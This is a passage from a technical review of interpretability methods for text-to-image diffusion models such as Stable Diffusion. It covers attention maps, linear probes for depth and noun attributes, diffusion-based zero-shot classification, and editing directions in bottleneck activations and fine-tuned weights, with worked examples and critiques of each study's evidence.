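Bae and colleagues ranked the channels of all heads together. Removing the top 15 to 20 per cent from Stable Diffusion 2.1 eliminated the concept from the pictures, and removing more than 30 per cent could damage the pictures in general. They also tried keeping only a concept's channels. For Van Gogh, this left patterns of his style without a scene, and for neon light, it left glowing edges where signs would be. For nudity, it left complete human figures in their surroundings. They infer that concepts with definite content need a more complete representation than styles do. This inference rests on the single case of nudity, and they did not test animals, but a dog is also definite content, so its channels might produce whole dogs.

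They also measured the removal of nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts designed to provoke it. Removing the top fifth of the channels reduced the share of pictures that a detector flagged from 97.9 to 41.1 per cent on the most difficult set of prompts and from 25.0 to 4.2 per cent on another. An earlier method that edits the weights directly reduced the share on the most difficult set to 10.5 per cent. The selected channels clearly contribute to the concept, but the model can still produce nudity without them. A fifth of all channels is a lot to remove, so it would help to know how much removing a random fifth changes the same pictures.

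Unlike an attention map, this method examines content, and its results are tested by changing the model. Applying it to the prompts "a park" and "a dog in a park" could show which channels carry the difference that the dog makes.

### What a map of "dog" licenses one to say

A map records attention weights, not the vectors they multiply, so two pictures can have identical maps for a word and still receive quite different content from it. In the shovel experiment, Tang and colleagues held the maps fixed and changed only the adjective, and the shed still changed.

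A strong map does not prove that the word made a difference either. Zawar and colleagues compared DAAM with a measure of how much the text $y$ changes the denoiser's prediction for an image $x$:

$$i(y;x)=\frac12\int \mathbb E_{\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid y)\rVert^2\,\right]d\alpha$$

The first term is the predicted noise without the text and the second is the prediction with it; the integral runs over all noise levels $\alpha$. For pairs of words, they divided this information into what each word contributes alone, what both supply (redundancy) and what arises only from the combination (synergy). In a picture of a laptop and a mouse, the map of "mouse" was strong on the mouse. But deleting "mouse" barely changed the picture, and the mouse was still there, whereas deleting "laptop" changed it drastically. Their redundancy map had marked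 the mouse as something both words supply.

The word "mouse" may still have contributed to the mouse in the first picture, and "laptop" may have made up for its absence in the second. Attention maps can't distinguish this from the possibility that "mouse" had no effect in the first picture. Neither could the information measure for single words, which was also high for "mouse". These are individual examples, but one is enough to show that a word can receive strong attention without being necessary for the object to appear.

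Weak attention to a word is also unreliable evidence that the word had little influence. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image position may receive information about the dog from the end marker or its copies even where the map for "dog" is dark. Other layers in the denoiser also pass information between image positions, so what enters at the dog's head can affect the grass around its feet. Adding the maps together also hides changes over time. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, saved the maps from each of 30 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found broad, shifting attention early on and much more stable maps later. They describe attention as an attribution signal, not a full account of the mechanism, and warn that people may take such displays as proof of cause. They don't claim that the same timing applies to FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.

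Suppose someone generates a picture of a dog on a lawn, and the map for "dog" is brightest over the animal. The map shows that in this picture, over all heads, layers and steps, the positions that became the dog gave more weight to the token "dog" than the positions that became grass. Given the benchmark results, they can also use it as a rough outline of the animal. They would have to remove the word and generate the picture again from the same seed to show that it was needed. To show that the word supplied the ears, they would have to change what the heads write while keeping the attention weights fixed, and see whether the ears change.

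## Testing with probes what the activations contain

An attention map shows how much of a word's vector each position receives, but not what the activations there contain. To find that out, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict a property of the picture from the activations alone, such as whether a position belongs to the dog or the lawn, or how far it is from the viewer. If the probe predicts correctly for pictures it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the property in a form that simple arithmetic can extract.

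### Fitting a probe

The experimenter chooses a property, labels a set of cases with it, runs the diffusion model on each case and saves the activations of one layer at one denoising step. The experimenter then fits a second model, the probe, to some of the cases, tests how well it predicts the property in the others, and compares its score with a baseline. Probes are usually linear because a more powerful model might compute the property itself from other information in the activations.

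Ridge regression is a common way to fit such a model. If $x_i$ is the activation vector of case $i$ and $y_i$ its label, the method finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-w^{\top}x_i-b\right)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights, with a strength of $\lambda$. The penalty matters because activations often contain far more numbers than there are cases. The bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 81,920 numbers per picture, and a probe with that many weights and no penalty could fit 1,000 ratings exactly even if the ratings were random. When every entry of the activations averages zero over the training cases, the solution is

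$$w=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}(y-\bar y),\qquad b=\bar y$$

where $X$ has one row per case and $\bar y$ is the average label.

Suppose the activations had only two entries and people had rated four nouns from 1 to 5 for "Is it hairy?" (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Noun | Activation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | 5 |
| horse | (1, −1) | 4 |
| carpet | (−1, 1) | 2 |
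| spoon | (−1, −1) | 1 |

Here $X^{\top}X=4I$ and $X^{\top}(y-\bar y)=(6,2)$, so $w=(6,2)/(4+\lambda)$ and $b=3$. With $\lambda=0$ the weights are (1.5, 0.5), and the probe reproduces all four ratings exactly. With $\lambda=1$ the weights shrink to (1.2, 0.4), and the predictions are 4.6, 3.8, 2.2 and 1.4, slightly different from the ratings.

We can test both probes on two new nouns, "fox", with activation (1, 2) and a rating of 4, and "brick", with activation (−1, −2) and a rating of 1. The probe without a penalty predicts 5.5 for "fox" and 0.5 for "brick", and the one with a penalty predicts 5 and 1. The root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, is 1.12 without the penalty and 0.71 with it. Guessing the average rating of 3 every time would give an RMSE of 1.58. Both probes did better than that, and the probe with the penalty, which fitted its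 training data less closely, did best. With only two test nouns, this could easily be luck.

### What a good score has to beat

A permutation test measures how likely such luck is. The experimenter shuffles the true labels among the test cases many times and counts how often the probe's predictions fit the shuffled labels better than the real ones:

$$p=\frac{\text{number of shuffles with a lower error}+1}{\text{number of shuffles}+1}$$

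A small $p$ makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't mean the predictions are good. With enough test cases, even a probe that barely improves on guessing the average will produce a small $p$.

Control tasks help check whether the probe has memorised its training cases. The experimenter gives each noun a random rating, the same for every picture of that noun, and trains the probe to predict these ratings. On new pictures of the same nouns, the probe can succeed only by recognising the noun and recalling its rating. If it predicts the random ratings nearly as well as it predicts hairiness, it may be predicting hairiness the same way. Testing on nouns that were absent from training rules this out, because the probe has no memorised ratings for them.

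A third baseline is an untrained copy of the network. Its random weights still turn the input into thousands of quantities, some of which will correlate with almost any property. Fitting the same probe to these activations shows how much of the score is due to the input and the architecture rather than to the network's training.

Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the information is present, and later layers might not use it. To test whether they do, the experimenter has to change the activations so that the probe's prediction changes, let the model finish the picture and check whether the picture has changed to match. A failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the information, which may sit in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

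### Depth and foreground in an unfinished picture

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) carried out this whole procedure, including the intervention, in *Beyond Surface Statistics*. They wanted to know whether Stable Diffusion, which learned from flat images, represents how far away things are. They generated 1,000 images with version 1.4 in 15 denoising steps, each from a different prompt and different noise. Two other networks supplied the labels. TRACER outlined the most eye-catching object in each finished image, and MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel. The researchers removed images that were distorted, offensive or without depth, and those in which TRACER found no object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 images to train the probes and 371 to test them.

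They fitted the probes to self-attention layers, in which image positions take in information from one another. The depth probe was

$$\hat d=\text{Interp}\left(W a_{l,t}\right)$$

where $a_{l,t}$ holds the activations of layer $l$ at step $t$, and Interp enlarges the result to the size of the image. The same weights $W$ apply at every position, so the probe for a layer 1,280 numbers wide has only 1,280 weights. The object probe gave each position two scores, one for "object" and one for "background". Chen and colleagues compared its outline $A$ with TRACER's outline $B$ using the Dice coefficient, $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap.

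| Activations from | Dice, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoiser (best result) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The final depth error is 0.47 in the paper's text and results table but 0.50 in a figure caption. An appendix gives errors of 0.474, 0.485 and 0.522 for three layers in one block, so 0.47 may be the error of the best layer and 0.50 the average of the three. Both values are about half the error of the untrained network.

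The scores climbed steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. Since the labels describe the finished image, an early score measures how well the activations predict that image. In one example, the probe found the object at the second step, when TRACER could find nothing in the decoded image. The comparison is a little unfair because TRACER was run on the decoded noisy latent. It might have done better on a decoded estimate of the finished latent, which the denoiser's prediction provides at every step.

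The probe results for the autoencoder's latent fit the earlier evidence that the latent depicts a scene without representing its contents in a form that is easy to extract. Even at the end of denoising, when the latent is clean, a linear probe could extract the main object fairly well but hardly any information about depth.

For the intervention, Chen and colleagues took the outline of the main object, shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, and used this as the target $d'$. They kept the probe $p$ fixed and adjusted the activations to reduce the difference between its output and the target, in essence by repeating

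$$a\leftarrow a-\eta\,\frac{\partial L\left(p(a),d'\right)}{\partial a}$$

with a small step size $\eta$. They did this during the first five denoising steps, in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's second half, and left the prompt and the starting noise unchanged. With five shifts for each test image, the median Dice coefficient between the requested outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69. It was 0.46 between the requested outline and the object in the original picture. A similar intervention on depth, in all self-attention layers during the first three steps, reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

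So the denoiser does use the information these probes detect. The interventions were compared only with making no change. A random change of the same size would have been a useful second baseline, though it would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place. It is less certain that the denoiser represents depth itself, because the depth probe could partly rely on features that correlate with distance in photographs, such as blur or the difference between floor and sky. In a few hand-made examples, the researchers added a second object to the depth map and moved it further back. The new object sometimes became blurred and sometimes smaller, as it should if the model links these cues to depth.

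### What people know about a noun

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, looked for general knowledge about kinds of things, rather than information about a single picture, such as a depth map. They used an existing collection of 1,000 nouns that people had rated from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes. A bear, for example, could have a 5 for "is it dangerous?" and a 1 for "is it lightweight?"

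The researchers used each noun alone as a prompt. They collected activations from all twelve layers of CLIP's text encoder, and from the U-Net's bottleneck and output at each of 50 denoising steps, with 50 different starting noises per noun. They reduced each set of activations to its principal components and fitted a separate ridge regression for every attribute. They split the nouns into five groups of 200 and tested on each group in turn, using probes trained on the other four.

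Almost every probe passed a permutation test with 2,500 shuffles, including 99.74 per cent of those on the finished latent. This is unsurprising for the finished latent, because the latent of a bear depicts a bear, and anything that tends to go with looking like a bear should be predictable from it to some extent. At CLIP's output, only four attributes failed in any of the five groups. For three of them, including "does it have feathers?", nearly all the nouns had the same rating, so a probe had little to learn from.

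The errors were lowest at the last layer of CLIP and higher at the bottleneck, where they hardly changed from step to step. They were highest at the U-Net's output, where they rose over the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the meaning comes from CLIP and that the denoiser only acts as a "visual decoder" for it.

They also found, to their surprise, that at every site the probes had higher errors on attributes of size, shape, material or parts than on non-spatial ones such as "do you love it?" However, the RMSE depends on how much the ratings vary. If nearly all nouns have the same rating, a probe can achieve a low error by guessing that rating. The comparison would be more convincing if each error were measured relative to the spread of that attribute's ratings.

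Probes for attributes of living things, such as having a tail, paws or four legs, had lower errors than average throughout. But a probe could do well on all of these attributes just by telling animals from objects. Testing whether the activations represent four-leggedness would require comparing different animals, such as dogs with ducks and snakes.

### Is the denoiser only a visual decoder?

The ratings in this experiment are about the noun, but the U-Net's activations are about a particular picture. If the model draws a close-up of a dog's head, the correct answer to "does it have a tail?" is still 5, even though no tail is visible. The probe also has to give the same answer for all 50 starting noises, so differences between the pictures interfere with its prediction. CLIP's output doesn't depend on the starting noise, so it is the same for all 50 pictures. A higher error in the U-Net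 may therefore mean that the information is harder to isolate there, rather than missing.

The probes also differed in how many inputs they took. The search for the best settings covered 80 to 160 principal components for CLIP, 600 to 1,100 for the bottleneck and 1,550 to 1,950 for the output. Choosing settings to suit each site is reasonable, but a probe with many more inputs is harder to fit to the same 1,000 nouns.

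This difference also affects another argument by Braunstein and colleagues, who compared the probes' weights for pairs of attributes. In 31.5 per cent of all pairs, the human ratings linked the two attributes but CLIP's probes did not. For the U-Net's output, the share was 4.0 per cent. They consider this a strength of CLIP, but CLIP's smaller probes would tend to show fewer links anyway, because two short lists of weights must be more alike than two long ones to count as related in a permutation test. The U-Net's output also agreed best with the human ratings, matching them on 75.8 per cent of pairs against CLIP's 64.8.

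The depth experiment shows more directly what the denoiser adds to the text vectors. The denoiser's activations contain the position and distance of the object in one particular picture, and changing those activations moves the object. Calling the denoiser a "visual decoder" is defensible if decoding includes working out a whole scene with objects at different distances, which is a large task. The nouns experiment supports a narrower claim, that general facts about what a word refers to are easiest to extract from CLIP's output.

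A denoiser also doesn't need a text encoder to organise its activations by content. Models trained on faces without text have directions for attributes such as a smile. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test such models, and that doing so would require ratings of pictures instead of nouns.

### Dog breeds without a prompt

One way to take the text encoder out of the test is to leave the prompt empty. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, in *Revelio*, encoded photographs of cats and dogs, added a little noise, passed the latents through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no text and trained a classifier to name the breed from the activations of one layer. (They also split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder.) These are the accuracies at noise level 25 out of 1,000:

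| Model | Layer | Breeds correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | bottleneck | 70.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | second block after the bottleneck | 88.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | bottleneck | 56.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | second block after the bottleneck | 84.7% |
| DiT | block 14 | 88.6% |

The word "Samoyed" never entered the model, so the information about the breed had to come from the photograph. DiT, a diffusion transformer, supports the same point because it has no text encoder and learned from numbered ImageNet categories. But many of those categories are dog breeds, so its training did involve telling breeds apart.

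The classifier makes these results harder to interpret than the depth scores. It has four convolutional layers and about 40 million weights, enough to do much of the recognition itself, and the photographs already show the breed. The differences between layers are better evidence, because the same kind of classifier did much worse on the bottleneck. The gap between layers was much smaller for Caltech-101, which has broader categories such as elephants and sailing ships. Kim and colleagues infer that the bottleneck mostly holds coarse shape and that finer details, such as those of a breed, are clearer in a later block. This also matters for the nouns experiment, because its U-Net probes used only the bottleneck and the output.

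### Turning the denoiser into a classifier

It's also possible to test what the model knows about breeds without training anything. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, added noise to a photograph and let the denoiser predict the noise under each candidate prompt. The prompt with the smallest average error wins:

$$\hat c=\arg\min_{c}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert\epsilon_i-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_i},t_i,c)\right\rVert^2$$

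If all the labels are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the most probable label is the one that makes the image most probable. The denoising error serves as a proxy for the image's probability, because a lower error corresponds to a higher value of a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood. Clark and Jaini (2023) used the same idea with Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*.

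Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, and the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed". The error varied greatly with the noise drawn, but the difference in error between the two prompts varied much less, so they used the same noise for every prompt. On the pet photographs, Stable Diffusion 2.0 named the breed correctly 87.3 per cent of the time, compared with 85.4 per cent for an early version of CLIP and 94.6 per cent for the larger OpenCLIP. A conventional classifier trained on pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from the breed names was correct on only 31.3 per cent of the real photographs. Generated pictures can therefore be a poor guide to how well the denoiser distinguishes breeds.

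OpenCLIP was better at breeds, but Stable Diffusion 2.0 was better at Winoground, a test with pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "a person sits and a dog stands" and "a person stands and a dog sits". Stable Diffusion scored 38.5 per cent and OpenCLIP 33.0, where guessing gives 25 and people score 89.5. The advantage is modest, but it can't come from the text encoder, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses OpenCLIP's. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion classifiers could handle position but not counting.

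### Shape, texture and background

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested what such a classifier relies on, using images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, out of all decisions that match either the shape or the texture. It was 99 per cent for Imagen, 93 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 96 per cent for people and 21 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

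Adding noise to an image removes fine texture first, so a classifier that works on noisy images has to rely more on shape. Jaini and colleagues checked this by training and testing a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise, and its shape bias rose to 78 per cent. The ResNet-50 never learned to generate images, so the noise alone, rather than learning to draw dogs, could explain most of the difference in shape bias.

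Noise doesn't fully explain the shape bias, though, because Parti, a model that generates images as a series of tokens without denoising, had a shape bias of 92 per cent. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), the shape bias of networks that combine a classifier and a generator rose as training gave more weight to generation, up to almost 70 per cent. The models' difficulty with rotated objects may be better evidence of what they have learned. All three models in the 2023 study were much worse than people at recognising such objects, and they also struggled to draw an upside-down dog when asked for one.

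The latest tests show that the scoring rule itself distorts the results. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP on 20 ImageNet categories and altered the backgrounds:

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
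| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion model lost 15 and 19 points on the conflicting backgrounds. OpenCLIP lost about 6 and 7, although the paper's summary puts its loss at about 2. Fathi and colleagues trace the problem to the sum over the whole image, in which a large background outweighs a small object. Large objects also outweigh smaller ones. The diffusion model rejected 95 per cent of wrong captions that misnamed the largest object in a scene, but only 59 per cent of those that misnamed a smaller object when the largest came last in the correct caption. OpenCLIP rejected 99.7 and 77 per cent. Tests on Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same tendencies.

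They also report that the diffusion model matches attributes to the right object more accurately than OpenCLIP in every category they tested. Their results contradict this for materials and textures, where the diffusion model was right in 7.9 per cent of two-object scenes and OpenCLIP in 25.9 per cent.

If Stable Diffusion misclassifies a small dog on an odd background, the denoiser may still have predicted the noise over the dog most accurately with the prompt "dog". Measuring the error only at the positions the dog covers would show whether it did.

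## Finding directions that change a face

Adding a direction to the activations changes a property of the picture, whereas a probe predicts that property from the activations. Most research on directions in diffusion models has used faces, partly because researchers had found decades earlier that faces fit a simple linear description.

### Faces as sums of a few patterns

In 1987, Lawrence Sirovich and Michael Kirby treated each photograph of a face as one long list of pixel values and looked for the principal components of a collection of such lists. A face $x$ is then approximately

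$$x\approx\bar x+\sum_{k=1}^{m}b_k u_k$$

where $\bar x$ is the average face, the $u_k$ are the components (later known as eigenfaces) and the coefficients $b_k$ describe this particular face. Active appearance models (1998) applied the same idea to the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, as well as to brightness. 3D morphable models (1999) applied it to the shape and colour of the head in three dimensions. According to *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), these techniques worked only on aligned, cropped frontal faces. If one person's eyes fall where another's eyebrows are, a weighted sum of the two photographs is a blur.

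Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce a picture from one input vector in a single pass. By 2020, researchers had found that adding a fixed vector to this input could make a face look older or change its gender. Some found these vectors by taking the principal components of many inputs. Others trained a linear classifier on labelled inputs and used the direction at right angles to its boundary. A diffusion model has no such compact input, because its starting noise has as many numbers as the picture or latent it turns into. Changing the noise directly can also distort the result, so researchers looked for directions inside the denoiser.

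### Changing the bottleneck but not the noise

*Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) found such directions in the bottleneck activations of the U-Net, which the paper calls h-space. It used models that each draw one kind of picture, such as celebrity portraits or close-ups of dogs' faces. These models have no text encoder and denoise pixels instead of a latent. In a similar model for 256 × 256 portraits, the bottleneck holds 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 numbers at each step, a sixth as many as the picture.

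Their method, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), changes the denoising loop. An ordinary step uses the predicted noise twice, first to estimate the finished picture and then to mix noise back in. Asyrp adds a shift $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck activations $h_t$, but only for the estimate:

$$x_s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\;\hat x_0(h_t+\Delta h_t)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\;\hat\epsilon(h_t)$$

Here $x_s$ is the noisy picture at the next lower noise level, $\hat x_0$ the estimate of the finished picture and $\hat\epsilon$ the predicted noise. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, explain that shifting both terms would let the second cancel the effect of the first. A quick calculation confirms this. Suppose the shift changes the predicted noise by $\delta$ at a level where $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$. Then $\hat x_0$ changes by $-\delta$. If $\bar\alpha_s=0.6$, this contributes $-\sqrt{0.6}\,\delta$,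 or about $-0.77\delta$, to $x_s$. If the noise term used the shifted prediction too, it would contribute $+\sqrt{0.4}\,\delta$, or about $0.63\delta$, leaving less than a fifth of the change.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, set out the full procedure for editing a photograph:

1. Run the deterministic version of the loop backwards to find the noise that leads to this photograph.
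2. Denoise with the asymmetric formula during the early steps, when the model produces the large-scale content.
3. Switch to the ordinary formula.
4. Add a little fresh noise at each of the last steps to improve the quality.

A small two-layer network computes the shift from $h_t$. Its training loss uses CLIP, and is low when the shift changes the picture's CLIP vector in the direction that leads from the text vector of one description, such as "a face", to that of another, such as "a smiling face".

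Kwon and colleagues list four properties of the bottleneck. The same shift has the same effect on different pictures (homogeneity). A larger shift has a stronger effect, and shifts for different attributes can be added together (linearity). Random shifts do little damage (robustness), and a shift works the same way at different steps (consistency). Because CLIP guided the search, these experiments don't show whether the model had already organised faces by attributes such as smiling, or whether the search found useful shifts in activations with no such order.

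### Directions from a model that never saw a caption

In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) found directions without using CLIP. Their face-generating model was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, without any text, so any structure in its activations can't have come from captions. They also added their directions to both terms of the formula, and found that Asyrp makes the edits stronger but isn't necessary.

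Swapping the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every step, while keeping all the noise fixed, also swapped high-level properties such as gender, but each picture kept its background. The background can stay the same because a U-Net has skip connections, which carry activations from its first half to its second half without going through the bottleneck. The bottleneck therefore doesn't hold a complete description of the picture.

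They then looked for directions without using labels. They generated many faces, saved the bottleneck activations and computed the principal components separately for each step. Several of the leading components changed the pose, the apparent gender, the age or the smile. Random directions of the same length barely changed the face, and longer ones ruined the picture. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg did not include this comparison with random directions when they moved objects by changing activations. Each edit used the same-numbered component at every step, such as the third, although the calculation doesn't ensure that the third component at one step corresponds to the third at the next. The edits were coherent, which suggests that the leading components do correspond.

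Principal components summarise many faces, so they tend to capture changes that affect the whole picture. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues asked which small shifts in the bottleneck would change the prediction for one particular face the most. The Jacobian contains the answer. It is the table of all the rates at which the outputs change with the inputs:

$$J_t=\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

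A small shift $v$ changes the network's output by $J_t v$. The unit vectors that maximise the length of this change, each at right angles to the ones before, are the leading right singular vectors of $J_t$. For this model, $J_t$ would have about 6.4 billion entries, so Haas and colleagues used power iteration, which avoids computing the full matrix. It starts with a random $v$, replaces it with $J_t^{\top}J_t v$, rescales it to length one and repeats. The component along the strongest direction grows fastest, so $v$ turns towards that direction. Each round needs only the derivative of the network's output along $v$ and one backward pass.

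Shifting along the resulting directions opened and closed the eyes and mouth or raised the eyebrows. Multiplying the output by a mask before taking the derivative finds the shifts that most affect a chosen region, such as the eyes.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network to find directions instead. The network applies one of $K$ numbered shifts at a random strength, and a second network predicts the number and strength from the pictures before and after. Training favours shifts with clearly different effects because they are easiest to identify. On handwritten digits, the first network initially turned every picture into the same meaningless patterns, which are also easy to identify. Adding a third network that penalised unrealistic pictures prevented this.

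When Haas and colleagues did use labels, the calculation was very simple. An existing classifier scored generated faces on 40 attributes from CelebA. For each attribute, they took the $n$ faces with the highest scores and the $n$ with the lowest, and averaged the differences between their activations:

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)$$

A few examples were enough to find a smile direction in the bottleneck. The same formula applied to the starting noise needed more than 200 examples for a similar result, so the attribute has a simpler form in the bottleneck than in the noise. The label "smile" came from the classifier, but a single vector could add a smile to face after face only if the activations were consistently organized. Adding the vector is an intervention, so its effect is stronger evidence than a probe's score, but it doesn't prove that the model moves along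 this exact vector when it generates a smile without the intervention.

### Other faces, other steps and other models

Directions from the Jacobian are computed for one face at one step, so they might not work on other faces or at other steps. Haas and colleagues applied them with equal strength to other faces and across all the steps, and show examples in which the same feature changes. They don't report how often this failed.

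All of these faces sit in roughly the same place in the frame. A bottleneck direction has separate entries for each of the 64 positions on the grid, so it can open the mouth by changing the positions where mouths always are. In a photograph with the face in one corner, the same vector might change a shoulder. Haas and colleagues found that principal components were less interpretable in models that generate churches and bedrooms, which have less regular layouts. The edits therefore can't establish whether the model represents facial parts wherever they appear.

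In Stable Diffusion, directions can also depend on the prompt. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a different Jacobian, the rates at which the bottleneck activations change with the noisy input. Its singular vectors are the changes to the input that affect the bottleneck most, and they vary with the prompt. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) differentiates the predicted noise, rather than the bottleneck activations, with respect to the conditioning input, which would be the text vectors in Stable Diffusion. Neither calculation needs labels, but someone has to look at the pictures to name the directions.

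Findings on consistency between steps are compatible, because the bottleneck activations for different concepts can change from step to step and still form separate clusters. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the activations for different artists' styles form separate clusters at all four noise levels tested. *Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) sampled the activations directly and found them noisy and inconsistent from step to step. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026), which computes a model's "average" picture of a concept, also describes a space that changes between steps. Likewise, a shift can have the same effect at two steps even if the activations it changes are very different.

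### Straight and curved paths

Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line, and a long enough line leads to activations that the denoiser never encounters in normal use. Part of the problem is their length, or norm:

$$\lVert h+\lambda\Delta h\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+2\lambda\langle h,\Delta h\rangle+\lambda^2\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

Even a shift at right angles to $h$, for which the middle term is zero, increases the norm of the activations. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, combined the bottleneck activations of two images to put the content of one into the other. Sun and colleagues cite that paper's finding that the norm at the bottleneck normally correlates with the norm of the activations in the skip connections, and that breaking this correlation produces visible flaws.

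Sun and colleagues instead move the activations along the surface of a sphere. If $p=h/\lVert h\rVert$ is the activation scaled to length one and $\xi$ is a shift at right angles to it, the edited activation is

$$\tilde h=\lVert h\rVert\left[\cos(\lVert\xi\rVert)\,p+\sin(\lVert\xi\rVert)\,\frac{\xi}{\lVert\xi\rVert}\right]$$

For example, take $h=(10,0)$ and a shift of $(0,5)$. The straight path ends at (10, 5), whose norm is 11.2. Moving the same distance along the circle turns $h$ by 0.5 radians, to (8.8, 4.8), and keeps the norm at 10. Sun and colleagues treat the sphere only as a local approximation of the space.

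Sun and colleagues use a GAN to find which way to move on the sphere. They reconstruct a photograph with the GAN, change one of the GAN's internal controls, and compare the bottleneck activations that the diffusion model's U-Net produces for the images before and after the change. They then train a separate network to predict the corresponding shift for the original photograph. Compared with Asyrp, the Fréchet inception distance fell from 53.9 to 26.8 on human faces and from 20.9 to 13.7 on animal faces. A measure of unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture fell from 0.18 to 0.08 on human faces and from 0.15 to 0.07 on animal faces.

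The curved path can't account for all of these gains, because the new method also gets its directions from a different source than Asyrp does and computes every shift from an unedited copy of the picture. The researchers introduced these changes one at a time in a series of example pictures, and report that the curved path helped preserve identity. The results are somewhat limited as evidence about the diffusion model, since another network defined the attributes.

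Other methods treat the space as curved in a more general way. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), an earlier version of the work on noisy inputs and the bottleneck, measures a small change to a noisy picture by how much it changes the bottleneck. Under such a measure, the shortest path between two pictures is usually curved. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) interpolates between images using a measure derived from the score, which is the predicted noise up to a scaling factor. Measuring distances by the finished pictures would be more direct, but *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that this requires the Jacobian of the entire chain of perhaps 100 denoising steps at every point on the path.

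### Sixty-five thousand copies of one model

An edit to the activations changes one picture. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* looks for directions in the weights instead, so that an edit changes every picture the model draws of a particular person. The method, weights2weights, starts from a photorealistic variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. For each of about 65,000 CelebA photographs, another generator produces ten pictures of the same person.
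2. A copy of the model learns to draw this person in response to "[v] person", where "[v]" is an identifier for the person. The training method, Dreambooth, also includes the model's own pictures of people in general, so that "person" keeps its usual meaning.
3. The training leaves the original weights $W$ alone and adds a small correction $\Delta W=BA$ to some of the matrices, where $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. This is low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in its smallest form. All the corrections for one person make up a list of 99,648 numbers.
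4. Principal component analysis reduces these lists to 1,000 coordinates each.
5. For each yes-or-no label in CelebA, a linear classifier learns to separate the copies with the attribute from those without it.

The researchers say they corrected only the query and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this would take 49,728 numbers. Including the same matrices in the self-attention layers brings the total to exactly 99,648, so the training probably changed both kinds of layer.

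A linear classifier's boundary is flat, and the vector at right angles to it, the normal $n$, is the quickest way from one side to the other. The edit is

$$\theta_{\text{edit}}=\theta+\alpha n$$

where $\theta$ holds one person's corrections and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The result is a new set of weights that draws the altered person with any seed and in any scene.

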